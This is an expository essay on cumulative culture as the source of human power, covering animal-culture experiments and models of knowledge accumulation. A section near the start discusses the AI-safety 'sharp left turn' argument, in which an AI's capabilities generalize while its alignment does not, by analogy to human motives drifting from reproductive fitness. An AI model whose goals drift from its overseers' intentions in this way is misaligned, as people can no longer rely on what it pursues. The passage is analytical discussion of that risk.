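# Cumulative culture as the explanation of human power

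## What needs explaining about human power, and the rival explanations

Cumulative culture is know-how that people learn from one another and improve over generations, until it goes beyond what any one person could invent alone. Tailored clothing and seagoing boats are early examples, and vaccines are a recent one. Many anthropologists and evolutionary biologists regard cumulative culture as the main source of human power over the rest of nature. Others put more emphasis on individuals' ability to reason, and some on a genetic change late in human evolution that made language possible.

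The rival explanations all address the capability surge, meaning the rise in what human populations can do, from stone flakes to space flight. This rise was fast compared with genetic change. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) traces part of it. People left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago, reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and reached the shore of the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. By 5,000 years ago they lived in nearly every land habitat outside Antarctica, a wider range than that of any other land vertebrate. Engines and spacecraft followed within a few thousand more years.

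Humans are not very different anatomically from their relatives. An adult human brain weighs about 1,400 grams and is three to four times the size of a great ape's, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. In scans of 91 people and 78 chimpanzees, the human brains were about 1.57 times as long and as high and 1.54 times as wide, which works out to a little under four times the volume (Xiang, Crow and Roberts 2019, *Cerebral torque is human specific and unrelated to brain size*). Average brain size in the human lineage rose gradually over three million years, according to an analysis of 94 fossils described in Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*.

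The genetic differences are also few, at least by some measures. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) dated the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. They found similar numbers of protein-coding genes across the apes, and counterparts in the other apes for at least 99 per cent of the human genes they looked for. But the familiar figure of 98 or 99 per cent shared DNA between humans and chimpanzees covers only the stretches that align well. Across the ape species they compared, between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of a genome did not align one-to-one with another's. Much of that is repetitive sequence, and some of it reflects the limits of alignment methods. The paper also lists a handful of genes found only in humans that other researchers have linked to the growth of the frontal cortex. The close similarity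 in genes therefore leaves open how much a small number of changes might do.

The difference in effect is much larger than these modest differences. Wnuk (2015), in *Brain Evolution*, lists cities, sonnets and rovers on Mars among the things that only humans produce. Chimpanzees do not build even small, simple cities. Output need not grow in proportion to brain size, and a small change can matter a great deal if it crosses some threshold. But anyone who thinks bigger brains explain cities still has to explain how brain size made them possible.

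### Three meanings of "capability"

The puzzle is difficult partly because it compares one animal's brain with a space programme, which is a collective achievement. "Capability" has at least three meanings here.

The first kind of ability is what an untaught individual can do, with no instruction, no tools to copy and perhaps no language. We never see this directly in ordinary life, because even a castaway was taught as a child. The second is what an individual can do after growing up among other people and learning from them. Most of what we call a person's abilities are of this kind, from long division to tracking a deer. The third is what a population can do with knowledge spread among its members, each of whom may hold only a small part of it. According to the handbook chapter *Cultural Evolution* (2015), no single person, however clever, could rebuild the modern world.

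A population's abilities can change without any change in the innate abilities of its members. A seventeen-year-old who has learned calculus can solve problems that defeated the mathematicians of antiquity, but nobody concludes that the seventeen-year-old is the better mathematician. A population can likewise gain enormously while its newborns stay just as they were. Brains could also improve for a long time without adding much to what the population can do, if each generation had to start over. Laboratory tests on apes and toddlers therefore give evidence about individuals, while excavated settlements give evidence about populations, and it takes a further argument to draw conclusions about one from the other.

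### Selection, learning and learning from others

Natural selection acts on genetic differences between individuals of a species that affect how many surviving offspring they leave. Genes that help their carriers leave more offspring become more common in the next generation. Biologists call success in passing on genes "fitness", and "inclusive fitness" also counts the copies passed on through relatives whom the individual helps. Natural selection has no foresight and proceeds only one generation at a time.

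Within-lifetime learning is the change that experience makes in one brain between birth and death. A child who touches a hot pan learns in a second to avoid it, a lesson that natural selection could instil only over many generations. What the child learns is lost when the learner dies, unless someone else acquires it through social learning. Social learning means learning from other individuals, or from the things they leave behind, by watching, imitating, listening or examining a finished tool.

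*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (Pope, 2023) explains how the three fit together by following a single generation. In most species, its members learn all their lives, but that learning is lost when they die, and only a slight shift in the balance of genes carries over to the next generation. Humans also pass on some of what they have learned before they die. This contrast is slightly overstated, since some other animals keep up simple traditions. Writers on machine learning describe evolution and learning as an outer and an inner loop. The outer loop is natural selection adjusting genes over generations, and the inner loop is the learning inside each brain that those genes build.

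Pope estimates the difference in speed. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for each step of selection. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns reaches the next, culture would still move roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. But Pope assumes the rate of two adjustments a second, and one adjustment in one brain is hardly comparable to one round of selection across a species. The figure is best taken to mean "very much faster", which the hot pan example already suggests.

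### The inner-loop account

An argument in AI safety, the inner-loop account, starts from that gap in speed. It holds that human capability grew through within-lifetime learning too fast for selection to keep it tied to reproductive fitness. The best-known statement of the account is in *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares 2022). Soares uses it to motivate the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains but its alignment does not. He offers the account as an analogy and does not number its steps, which are listed in order below.

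1. Brains learn far faster than natural selection changes genes.
2. The capability surge came from that learning, and not from selection for each new skill.
3. The surge came too fast for selection to reshape what people want.
4. Human capability therefore outran the conditions in which selection had tied behaviour to fitness.

Soares illustrates premise 2 with the Moon landing. Humanity reached the Moon without many earlier generations in which the worst rocket engineers died off. Human brains had evolved for other purposes and turned out to be capable of rocket engineering too.

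Premises 3 and 4 concern motives. Selection gave the ancestors of humans a taste for food and sex, rather than a wish to maximise their fitness, which they could not have understood. Those tastes were enough in the old environment, because eating and having sex generally led to surviving offspring. Modern people can understand fitness but, as Soares observes, they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children. Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, similarly contrasts the abilities of hominids, which extended as far as Moon landings, with their aims, which stopped matching reproductive fitness very well.

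Premise 4 follows from the other three, so the argument's soundness depends on them. Premise 1 is hard to dispute. In Premise 2, which looks just as secure, the phrase "that learning" has two possible meanings, and the cultural explanation depends on distinguishing them.

### What gets passed on

The surge in human power may have come from how much one brain can learn in a lifetime, or from many brains learning in succession, each starting where earlier ones had stopped. How fast people learn within a lifetime doesn't settle which explanation is right, because even a fast learner who starts from nothing gets only as far as one life allows.

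Suppose each generation of a small band works out ten useful techniques for itself. If it hands none of them on, every generation knows only ten, however quick its members are. If each generation hands on 90 per cent of all it knows, the stock grows until it reaches a hundred techniques, when the ten lost each generation equal the ten gained. At 99 per cent, the ceiling is a thousand. The band's members are no cleverer, but transmission fidelity, or how much of a skill survives being passed from one person to the next, has improved. Alexander (2019), in a *Book Review* of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, draws the same lesson from Henrich, that with imperfect copying, gains and losses come into balance and a society's technology settles at some level. The real effect of fidelity should be steeper than in this example, since new techniques often build on old ones, so a larger stock gives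 inventors more to work with.

The cultural explanation therefore amends premise 2. Under the amended premise, human capability surged because people passed on and added to what they learned in their lifetimes, not because selection favored each new skill. Each person learns only a little in a lifetime, but the knowledge people pass on accumulates across generations.

The rest of the inner-loop account can survive the amendment. Fast learning still supplies the material, so premise 1 stays, and a growing culture can outpace genetic change in motives just as a growing intellect could. Only the trigger changes. Pope argues that brains improved smoothly for a long time without much effect, and that capability took off once people could carry knowledge across generations. Byrnes replies that passing ideas between people is only half of the process, because somebody or something also has to sort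 the good ideas from the bad, and later ideas have to build on the ones that survive. His reply is about AI forecasts, but it also matters for the human case because the sorting may require good judgement in individual brains.

### Three explanations and what they predict

The cultural explanation is that accumulated, transmitted know-how is the main source of the surge. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, Henrich (2023) argues that each generation inherits selected information from the one before, recombines and filters it, and passes on a larger and better-adapted body of information. Much of this happens unintentionally. Henrich dates the start of the process to well over a million years ago and attributes it to a change in ecological conditions, not a prior genetic change. Larger and better-connected populations should accumulate know-how faster because they have more people to make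 discoveries and to learn from.

According to the individual-intelligence explanation, human power comes mainly from better reasoning in individual brains. Pinker (2010) develops a version of this in *The Cognitive Niche*, which takes its name from work by John Tooby and Irven DeVore in 1987. Nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Predators normally adapt to these defences through slow genetic change. Humans can think of a trap, try it and improve it within a lifetime, while the prey can adapt only over many generations. This reasoning draws on intuitive theories of how objects, living things and other minds behave. The explanation is premise 2 on its first reading, unamended.

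In Pinker's account, however, humans solve problems together, and language and cooperation multiply the value of their intelligence. One of his examples is a Yanomamö armadillo hunt in the Amazon. The hunters smoke the animal out with material from old termite nests and seal the burrow's other exits. When digging fails, one of them twirls a knotted vine down the hole while the others listen at the surface for the place to dig. Pinker says that earlier generations had handed down some of this and that the hunters improvised the rest on the spot.

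According to the genetic-change explanation, a late mutation, or a small set of them, set off the surge, usually by making language possible. Xiang and colleagues propose something similar. In their scans, human brains had a characteristic twist between left and right that chimpanzee brains lacked, which they consider consistent with a single genetic change of large effect, possibly connected with language. But a comparison of two living species cannot show that the change was late or single. Henrich rejects all such proposals as a search for a "genetic magic bullet".

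| Explanation | A person cut off from others' knowledge | Timing of the surge | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural | Fares badly in a strange habitat, however intelligent | Follows better transmission and larger, better-connected populations; can stall or go backwards | Genetic change follows culture and favours learning from others |
| Individual-intelligence | Works out much of what local people know, given time | Follows growth in reasoning power | Many variants that affect reasoning, with signs of selection |
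| Genetic-change | Has the new faculty, so far as it develops without teaching | Sudden, once the change has spread | One or a few late variants, shared by all living people |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. The individual-intelligence explanation's prediction about isolated people comes from its critics. Boyd and colleagues reason that if superior cognition alone lets humans adapt anywhere, a lone person should be able to acquire the local knowledge. Henrich's cases of stranded explorers bear on this prediction, but they are mainly evidence against the claim that cognition alone is enough, which Pinker does not make. Pinker prefers to test his explanation by looking for statistical evidence of selection in the human genome, but selection for reasoning and selection for learning from others might leave similar marks. The genetic-change explanation makes a sharper prediction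 about timing than about isolated people. If the new faculty is language, a child would need to hear speech to develop it, and so would be helpless alone on any of the three views.

The explanations can also be partly true together, and their defenders concede a good deal to one another. Boyd and colleagues think that the average human probably is smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. They deny only that this is enough to explain human power. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd 2020) begins from an ape ancestor that was already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on culture. Culture may then have driven genetic change. *The origins of human cumulative culture* treats human culture as the source of the advanced abilities that other researchers think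 caused it, because dependence on shared know-how favoured individuals who were good at acquiring it and passing it on. This mutual influence between genes and culture is called gene-culture coevolution. A mutation that improved speech could also have been part of this process, by making cultural transmission more accurate.

If culture and brains each multiply the other's effect, there may be no answer to what percentage of human power is due to each, just as there is no answer to how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. We can still ask whether culture or brains grew during the period when human power did.

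## Cumulative culture defined, and how far other animals have it

If cumulative culture is the main source of human power, other animals should lack it or have much less of it. Whether this is true depends partly on how cumulative culture is defined. In many species, animals learn from one another, and in some, neighbouring groups maintain different habits, so a useful definition must be narrower than that of culture in general.

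A tradition is a behaviour that animals learn from one another and that persists in a group. Meerkat pups, for example, learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced. The habit spreads, but no meerkat improves on it. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, use this case to distinguish traditions from cumulative culture. They also don't count first names as cumulative culture. People learn names from one another and fashions in them change, but today's names work no better than those of a century ago.

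Cumulative culture requires what the psychologist Michael Tomasello called the ratchet effect. A ratchet has angled teeth that let a bar or cog move in only one direction. In Tomasello's account, someone invents a crude version of a tool or practice, and someone else later improves it. Others adopt the improved version, perhaps unchanged for many generations, until another person improves it again. The improvements last because each learner starts from the latest version.

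Mesoudi and Thornton turn this description into four core criteria:

1. An individual or group produces a new or modified behaviour.
2. Others acquire it through social learning.
3. It improves performance, for instance by saving energy or giving a sharper blade.
4. These steps repeat, so that performance keeps improving.

Better performance does not always lead to more offspring. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that knowledge of quantum physics brings a salary and some status, but not necessarily children. Culture can therefore accumulate without increasing genetic fitness, as the inner-loop account requires.

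They also list five extended criteria, which they found only in human culture. Some traits depend on others, as calculus depends on arithmetic. A line of development can split, as hunting weapons did into the bow and the spear-thrower, and separate lines can combine. Since 1870, a growing share of patents has combined two or more earlier ones. A trait can take on a new function. Shipbuilders, for example, hung rudders on iron hinges first made for castle and cathedral doors. Finally, an invention can create a new problem to work on, as the motor car did for makers of rubber tyres.

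Many researchers also require that the result exceed what one individual could invent alone. Mesoudi and Thornton leave this condition out of the core criteria and treat it as a consequence of the extended ones. Whether other animals qualify depends heavily on this choice. *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* reports that no nonhuman species met the stricter condition when Dean and colleagues applied it in a review.

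### Behaviour each animal could reinvent

Some groups of chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and others do not. This apparently cultural difference could arise without copying if each nut-cracker worked out the technique for itself after noticing that others found food near stones. Tennie, Call and Tomasello argued in 2009 that ape traditions arise in this way. They use the term "zone of latent solutions" for everything that members of a species could invent individually under suitable conditions. On this view, apes learn from one another where food is and which objects are worth handling, but they do not copy know-how, the way to carry out a technique.

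Supporters of this view cite captive apes that invented a behaviour without having seen it (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*). Chimpanzees have done so with nut cracking and with scooping algae out of water, and gorillas with a method of eating nettles.

An animal's failure to invent something is harder to interpret. For more than a year, Koops and colleagues gave wild chimpanzees that did not crack nuts everything they needed to do so, along with nuts already opened. About 20 animals made roughly 100 visits, and none learned to crack nuts. Tennie and Call replied that the animals may have been unmotivated or past the age for learning. Koops, Biro and colleagues (2023) stood by their conclusion in *Appropriate knowledge of wild chimpanzee behavior (‘know-what’) and field experimental protocols (‘know-how’)*.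 A skill can also be rare even though animals are able to invent it. In an experiment listed in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, five chimpanzees tested alone invented only part of a tool-making sequence, but some animals in a group without a demonstrator eventually discovered all of it.

Nobody can run the equivalent test on humans because, as Mesoudi and Thornton note, people have already acquired a huge amount of culture before they enter the laboratory, and they stay for a few hours at most.

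### Pigeons that fly straighter

One of the best-known candidates for cumulative culture in animals comes from homing pigeons. Sasaki and Biro (2017), in *Cumulative culture can emerge from collective intelligence in animal groups*, released birds 8.6 kilometres from home. In each of ten chains, one pigeon flew home alone 12 times, enough to settle on a habitual route. It then made 12 flights with a bird new to the site. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with another newcomer, and repeated this until each chain had run for five "generations". For comparison, ten pigeons made all 60 flights alone, and ten pairs made them without changing partners.

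Between the first generation and the fifth, the chains shortened their routes by 1.2 kilometres. The lone birds shortened theirs by only 0.05 kilometres over the same number of flights, and the fixed pairs' routes grew slightly longer. Routes within a chain also resembled each other more than routes from different chains did, so birds were passing on information about the route. The samples were small, with eight chains and six fixed pairs left at the end. Sasaki and Biro acknowledge that the routes became more efficient but not more complex, and that they could not get any shorter than a straight line.

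Mesoudi and Thornton accepted this as one of only two animal studies that met all four core criteria. Later work showed that the birds need to do very little to produce this result. Dalmaijer (2024), in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, simulated travellers that knew roughly where home was, stayed near their partners, remembered landmarks and avoided sharp turns. They couldn't judge whether one route was better than another, but their routes still improved when newcomers replaced experienced partners. An experienced traveller follows the bends in its remembered route, while a newcomer has no route to remember and tends to pull the pair slightly towards home. The newcomer then memorises the straighter route and follows it with its next partner.

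In *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*, Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026) returned to the data from the real birds. They built artificial chains from the lone pigeons' routes and tried seven ways of merging two routes into one, from plain averaging to always taking the shorter route. Only averaging matched both the real birds' progress and the roughly equal influence of newcomers and experienced birds. Averaging works because when two birds err in different directions, their errors partly cancel. It also quickly reduces the influence of earlier routes, since the last bird supplies half of the final route and the bird before it a quarter. Chains of five birds did about as well as an ordinary flock of two.

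The pigeons therefore meet the core criteria if only the outcome counts, but not if the animals must keep the better version because it is better. The stricter requirement seems closer to what Tomasello had in mind. Averaging helps pigeons because their errors scatter around a correct answer that already exists. Averaging the designs of existing spears would never produce a new tool such as the bow.

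### Bumblebees and chimpanzees with puzzle boxes

Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 bear on the stricter condition. In both, researchers gave animals a long time to solve a puzzle box unaided, then introduced a trained demonstrator.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box that held sugar solution under a rotating lid. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, with no reward for doing so, before it could push the red tab that turned the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The bees being trained as demonstrators would not touch the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward beneath it. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence after foraging beside a demonstrator for at most about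 13 hours.

All five bees that learned to open the box had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned to open it. A bee that followed close behind a squeezing demonstrator made much the same movement itself, so it may have learned the two steps as one without needing to imitate. Bridges and colleagues cannot rule out that one bee in a million would open the box alone. But the unaided trials lasted longer than a bumblebee's average foraging life, which an earlier study put at about eight days.

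Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. The team included Call, who had helped propose the zone of latent solutions. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a sprung drawer, hold it open and insert the ball. Each group had a box and about 75 balls for three months, but no chimpanzee worked the mechanism. The animals clearly wanted the peanuts, since each group once broke off the lid and took them.

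The researchers then trained one female from each group. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the technique. One of them, Rachel, succeeded after watching nine successful attempts, while Renate watched 406 and never learned. Although the set-up had changed slightly, with a person now supplying the peanuts by hand, chimpanzees that had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. At the low end of the team's estimate, a typical female that had watched ten successes would learn 5.6 times as fast as one that had watched none. This is good evidence of social learning, though the team leaves open whether the chimpanzees copied the know-how itself or picked up simpler cues about what to use and where.

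Copying has not always worked, even at the same sanctuary. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees tested under six social learning conditions did not learn the skill.

These experiments weaken the claim that only humans can learn from others what they fail to invent themselves. But they do not show accumulation, because the experimenters devised the techniques and the animals had no further improvement to make. Dean and colleagues had tested for such improvement in 2012 with a three-stage puzzle box whose later stages gave better food. Mesoudi and Thornton report that chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys failed to build on what they had learned to reach the higher stages. Children can build on what they have learned, and in a separate experiment by McGuigan and colleagues they made longer stick tools out of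 shorter ones to get rewards from a puzzle box.

### Tool sets in wild chimpanzees

Wild chimpanzees may have improved on earlier techniques over thousands of years, although the chimpanzees in Dean's experiment failed to do so. In the Congo region, some use several tools in sequence to catch termites, according to the University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*. They dig a tunnel to an underground nest with a strong stick. Then they pull a plant stem through their teeth to give it a brush-like tip, thread it down the tunnel and eat the termites that bite it. Sticks and stems rot, so archaeologists cannot trace the history of these tools.

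Gunasekaram and colleagues looked for that history by comparing genetic links between chimpanzee populations with the behaviours those populations share, in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024). They used DNA from 240 chimpanzees in 35 communities, according to Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation*. Shared stretches of DNA showed contact within the past 5,000 years, and rare variants showed links up to 15,000 years old. The researchers also mapped 15 foraging behaviours and sorted them into those that need no tools, one tool or a tool set.

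Chimpanzee communities were more likely to share tool sets if there had been migration between them in the past, but this was not true of the simplest behaviours. Female chimpanzees usually move to a new group when they mature, so they could have carried techniques with them. Communities with a tool set also had genetic links to communities with only its simpler components, which we would expect if chimpanzees had built up the set piece by piece.

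This is a correlation, and nobody has watched a tool set develop. Related communities might also share a habitat, or inherited tendencies, that lead to the same technique, but then one would expect the simple behaviours to follow the genetic links as well. If Gunasekaram and colleagues are right, chimpanzees meet the core criteria and at least one of the extended ones, since a fishing probe is of little use in hard soil until something has dug the tunnel. Andrea Migliano, a senior author of the study, still says chimpanzee cumulative culture is at an early stage.

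### Is human culture different because it is open-ended?

Several specialists now reject the idea that cumulative culture is unique to humans. Thornton and Mesoudi, in *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues*, consider it untenable. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, go further and argue that accumulation is unlikely to explain human dominance. They compare human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance (the passing on of chemical marks that affect how genes work without altering the genes) and parental effects (the influence of a parent's condition or behaviour on its offspring). They find cumulative change and faithful transmission outside human culture too. Human culture differs in that it "never has to stop", Morgan told SciTechDaily.

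The experiments fit this claim, but they could hardly have produced any other result. In every animal experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton reviewed, a single trait could improve only up to a fixed optimum. Pigeons, for example, cannot improve on a straight route home, so a chain of pigeons that stops improving there reveals little about whether pigeon culture is open-ended.

Wild chimpanzees were cracking nuts with stone hammers more than 4,000 years ago, and capuchins more than 3,000 years ago, according to the 2025 review *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*. Neither has since developed anything like human technology. The same review describes bighorn sheep that people moved into areas where earlier populations had died out. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades and generations their migrations grew longer and individuals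 got better at reaching fresh grazing higher up. This may well be cumulative culture, but the mountain and the grass limit how much a migration can improve. *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, in The Conversation, observes that animal cultures also cover only a few activities, such as feeding and courtship, while the list of human ones keeps growing.

"Never has to stop" is nonetheless hard to test, because nobody can observe an endless process. Tomasello's description allows for many generations without change, so a human tradition can look closed for a long time. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* draws a distinction that is easier to check, between improvement within a given set of natural phenomena and the use of more and more phenomena. A better-balanced spear still relies on the thrower's arm, whereas a bow stores energy in bent wood and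 a gun releases it from burning powder. Pigeon routes and sheep migrations improve only within the set of phenomena the animals already use. For any animal tradition, one could ask whether it has ever brought a new phenomenon into use.

Morgan and Feldman argue more convincingly that cumulative culture is not unique to humans than that it doesn't explain human power. Other animals may accumulate a little, but a difference of degree can still produce an open-ended process. Suppose a population loses 10 per cent of its techniques each generation. If it invents new ones equal to 9 per cent of its stock, the stock shrinks, but if it invents 11 per cent, the stock grows for as long as those rates last. Two populations that differ only slightly in how well they learn and invent could therefore end up with very different numbers of techniques.

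Mesoudi and Thornton note that culture that meets their extended criteria becomes harder to learn as it grows, because each new step depends on earlier ones and opens up more possibilities. Pigeons don't have this problem, because a straighter route is no harder to learn than a crooked one.

### Why only one lineage took off

These findings complicate premise 2 of the inner-loop account, even as amended to credit accumulated know-how. Chimpanzees also pass on techniques and have probably added to a few of them, and their lineage has had as long to do so as ours since the two separated. Something else must explain why only humans accumulated so much know-how.

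Limited social contact is one possible explanation for why other animals accumulate little culture. Gunasekaram and colleagues suggest that chimpanzee groups have too little contact for much to accumulate, and that early humans began to move between groups more freely. Bumblebees are an extreme case because, in temperate regions, their colonies usually last a single generation and the surviving young queens have little chance to learn from experienced foragers. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* introduces a study by Denton and colleagues that extends standard models of cultural change and finds several barriers to accumulation instead of one.

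But the barrier might also lie in individual brains, in how well an animal copies or judges which version to keep. If so, the individual-intelligence explanation would regain some of the plausibility it lost with the amendment.

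## When copying pays and when knowledge accumulates

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed with a simple model that copying can spread through a population without making its members better off on average, even though it saves individuals the work of trial and error.

### Rogers' paradox

Rogers' model has two types of learner. Individual learners find out for themselves what works, which takes effort but always brings the same benefit. Copiers avoid that effort by imitating others. Copying works well while copiers are rare, because nearly everyone they imitate has checked what works. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* explains that copying fails when most copiers are imitating other copiers, because errors then spread and nobody corrects them.

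Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 units of fitness and costs 4 to discover, so that an individual learner nets 6. In one generation out of ten the environment changes and everything people knew becomes useless. A lone copier among individual learners is right nine times in ten and nets 9 on average, so copiers leave more offspring and become more common. If a share *p* of the population copies, a copier's chance of being right settles at

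q = 0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

When five people in six are copiers, *q* has fallen to 0.6. A copier now nets 6, the same as an individual learner, so the average is also 6, as it was before anyone copied.

Copying already takes no effort in this example, so making it easier cannot help. The individual learners' payoff stays the same, and copiers multiply until their payoff falls to the same level. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* derives a similar decline in a game where agents search for good options. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* adds age groups to Rogers' model and finds that the paradox remains.

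According to the same paper, culture must make individual learning easier or more accurate to solve this problem. Enquist and colleagues proposed "critical" learners, who copy first and work out a behaviour for themselves only if the copied one works poorly. Suppose everyone in the example does this and can tell whether a behaviour works without reducing their payoff. Everyone ends up with the right behaviour, and individual learning reduces their payoff by 4 only in the one generation in ten when the environment has changed. The average payoff rises from 6 to 9.6.

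Copying successful people also helps, especially where trial and error gives little feedback. A Windsor knot with nine of its ten steps right usually fails, and the learner can't tell from the failure which step was wrong. Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, tested this with 80 students who designed virtual arrowheads for simulated hunts. In the easier version of the task, scores rose gradually as a design approached the best one. In the harder version, scores improved little until a design was very close to the best one. Students working alone finished about 119 points lower, out of 1,000, in the harder version. The gap was only about 50 points for students who could copy one of five demonstrators, and most of that disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the demonstrators. Students still copied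 less than would have been best for them.

Selective copying has limited benefits if nobody improves on what they copy. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* shows in a model that selective copiers make a population's shared knowledge more accurate only up to a ceiling, after which Rogers' paradox returns. Rogers' individual learners always start from nothing, so their payoff stays fixed. With cumulative improvement, people start from a copied technique and spend the same effort improving it, so they can reach techniques that no one starting from nothing would find.

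### Why cumulative culture is hard to start

In 1996, Boyd and Richerson proposed a reason why few species have evolved the brains to copy and improve complicated techniques, even though doing so is very useful. Learning such techniques by observation requires traits that have disadvantages, such as a larger brain and a long period of dependence on adults. The benefits outweigh these disadvantages only if other individuals know something that the learner could not easily have found alone. The first animal born with these traits lives among others who know nothing of the kind, so it gains little from them, and selection cannot preserve traits because they would be useful later.

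Biologists call this a fitness valley, in which a population would have to pass through a worse state to reach a better one. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* simulates crossing such a valley. When the simulated animals already relied on social learning, large brains and heavy social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once transmission fidelity exceeded about 85 per cent. When the animals began as mostly individual learners, which is the more plausible starting point according to the paper, fidelity had to be nearly perfect. The paper notes that the model may exaggerate the difficulty because it was deliberately biased against social learning. Still, the comparison shows that a population can cross the valley more easily if its members already learn a little from one another for other reasons. Chimpanzees do, and the ancestors they share with humans probably did too.

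In a 2008 model, Enquist and colleagues found that individual creativity could have come before imitation, because inventive individuals give imitators something worth copying. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, reaches a related conclusion by simulating foragers who must learn which mushrooms are poisonous. The simulations varied how many features of a mushroom, such as cap colour or spots, the foragers could take in. Learning from others helped most when foragers noticed a moderate number of features. Those who noticed very little had nothing useful to teach one another, and those who noticed almost everything hardly needed help. In simple environments, foragers who noticed little could even do worse by letting others' mistakes influence their beliefs.

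These two models, one of mushrooms and one of hypothetical brains, can't date the start of human culture. They suggest that better individual learning and social learning may have depended on each other at the beginning. Copying could fail to benefit a species that is too poor at individual learning, and on Taylor-Davies's results it could also add little for a species that is very good at it.

### How large can a stock of knowledge grow?

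The earlier example of a band that works out ten techniques in each generation follows a simple rule:

K′ = (1 − l)K + g

Here *K* is the number of techniques a population has in one generation and *K′* is the number in the next. Each generation, the population loses a share *l* of its techniques and discovers *g* new ones. The stock stops growing at *K* = *g*/*l*, which gives the earlier ceiling of 1,000 for a band that makes 10 discoveries a generation and loses 1 per cent of its techniques. If the band loses 20 per cent instead, the ceiling is 50, and it would need 200 discoveries a generation to reach 1,000.

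Better transmission also means that the stock of knowledge takes much longer to approach its ceiling. At a 20 per cent loss, the stock covers half the remaining distance in about three generations. At 1 per cent, that takes 69 generations, or about 1,700 years if a generation lasts 25 years. A culture's knowledge could therefore grow for thousands of years and seem to have no limit, even though its ceiling is fixed.

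Lewis and Laland reached a similar conclusion in 2012. In their model, small improvements in copying fidelity mattered far more than the rate of entirely new inventions. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* gives the intuition that when copying is poor, people have to spend their time reinventing what others already knew.

So far the number of discoveries has stayed the same however much people know. If people also make *r* new discoveries for each technique they can build on, the rule becomes

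K′ = (1 − l + r)K + g

If the band loses 10 per cent of its techniques each generation and existing techniques don't lead to new ones, its stock levels off at 100 techniques. If existing techniques add 5 per cent to the stock each generation, the ceiling rises to 200, and at 9 per cent it is 1,000. At 11 per cent there is no ceiling, and the stock eventually grows by 1 per cent a generation, doubling about every 70 generations. Enquist and colleagues likewise found in 2008 that transmission alone cannot make culture grow exponentially unless culture also makes people more creative.

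This rule's weak point is that it assumes a constant loss rate, although a larger stock of knowledge should be harder to pass on. People can offset this by specialising, so that nobody has to learn everything, or by teaching better. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, people in many hunter-gatherer societies teach children by letting them watch, perhaps slowing down the actions. Many herding societies instruct children more explicitly, and compulsory schooling followed the Industrial Revolution. Cultural changes can thus make learning more accurate without changing the learners' genes.

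### Henrich's equation

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) asked how gains and losses in skill depend on the number of people who learn from one another. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

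Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The most common result falls short of the expert's skill by an amount *a*, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. The width of the curve, *b*, measures how much learners differ from one another. The change in average skill over a generation follows in three steps:

1. In a population of *N* people, the best person exceeds the average by about *b* ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. More people means a better best.
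2. The average copy of the best person falls short by *a* − 0.577*b*. The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, and it appears because the long tail pulls the average above the most common result.
3. Subtracting the shortfall from the expert's lead gives the change:

change in mean skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves if the right-hand side is positive and deteriorates if it is negative. Variation among learners helps, because some of the variation consists of lucky errors that the next generation can copy. Setting the change to zero gives the critical population, the smallest that can keep up the skill:

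N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

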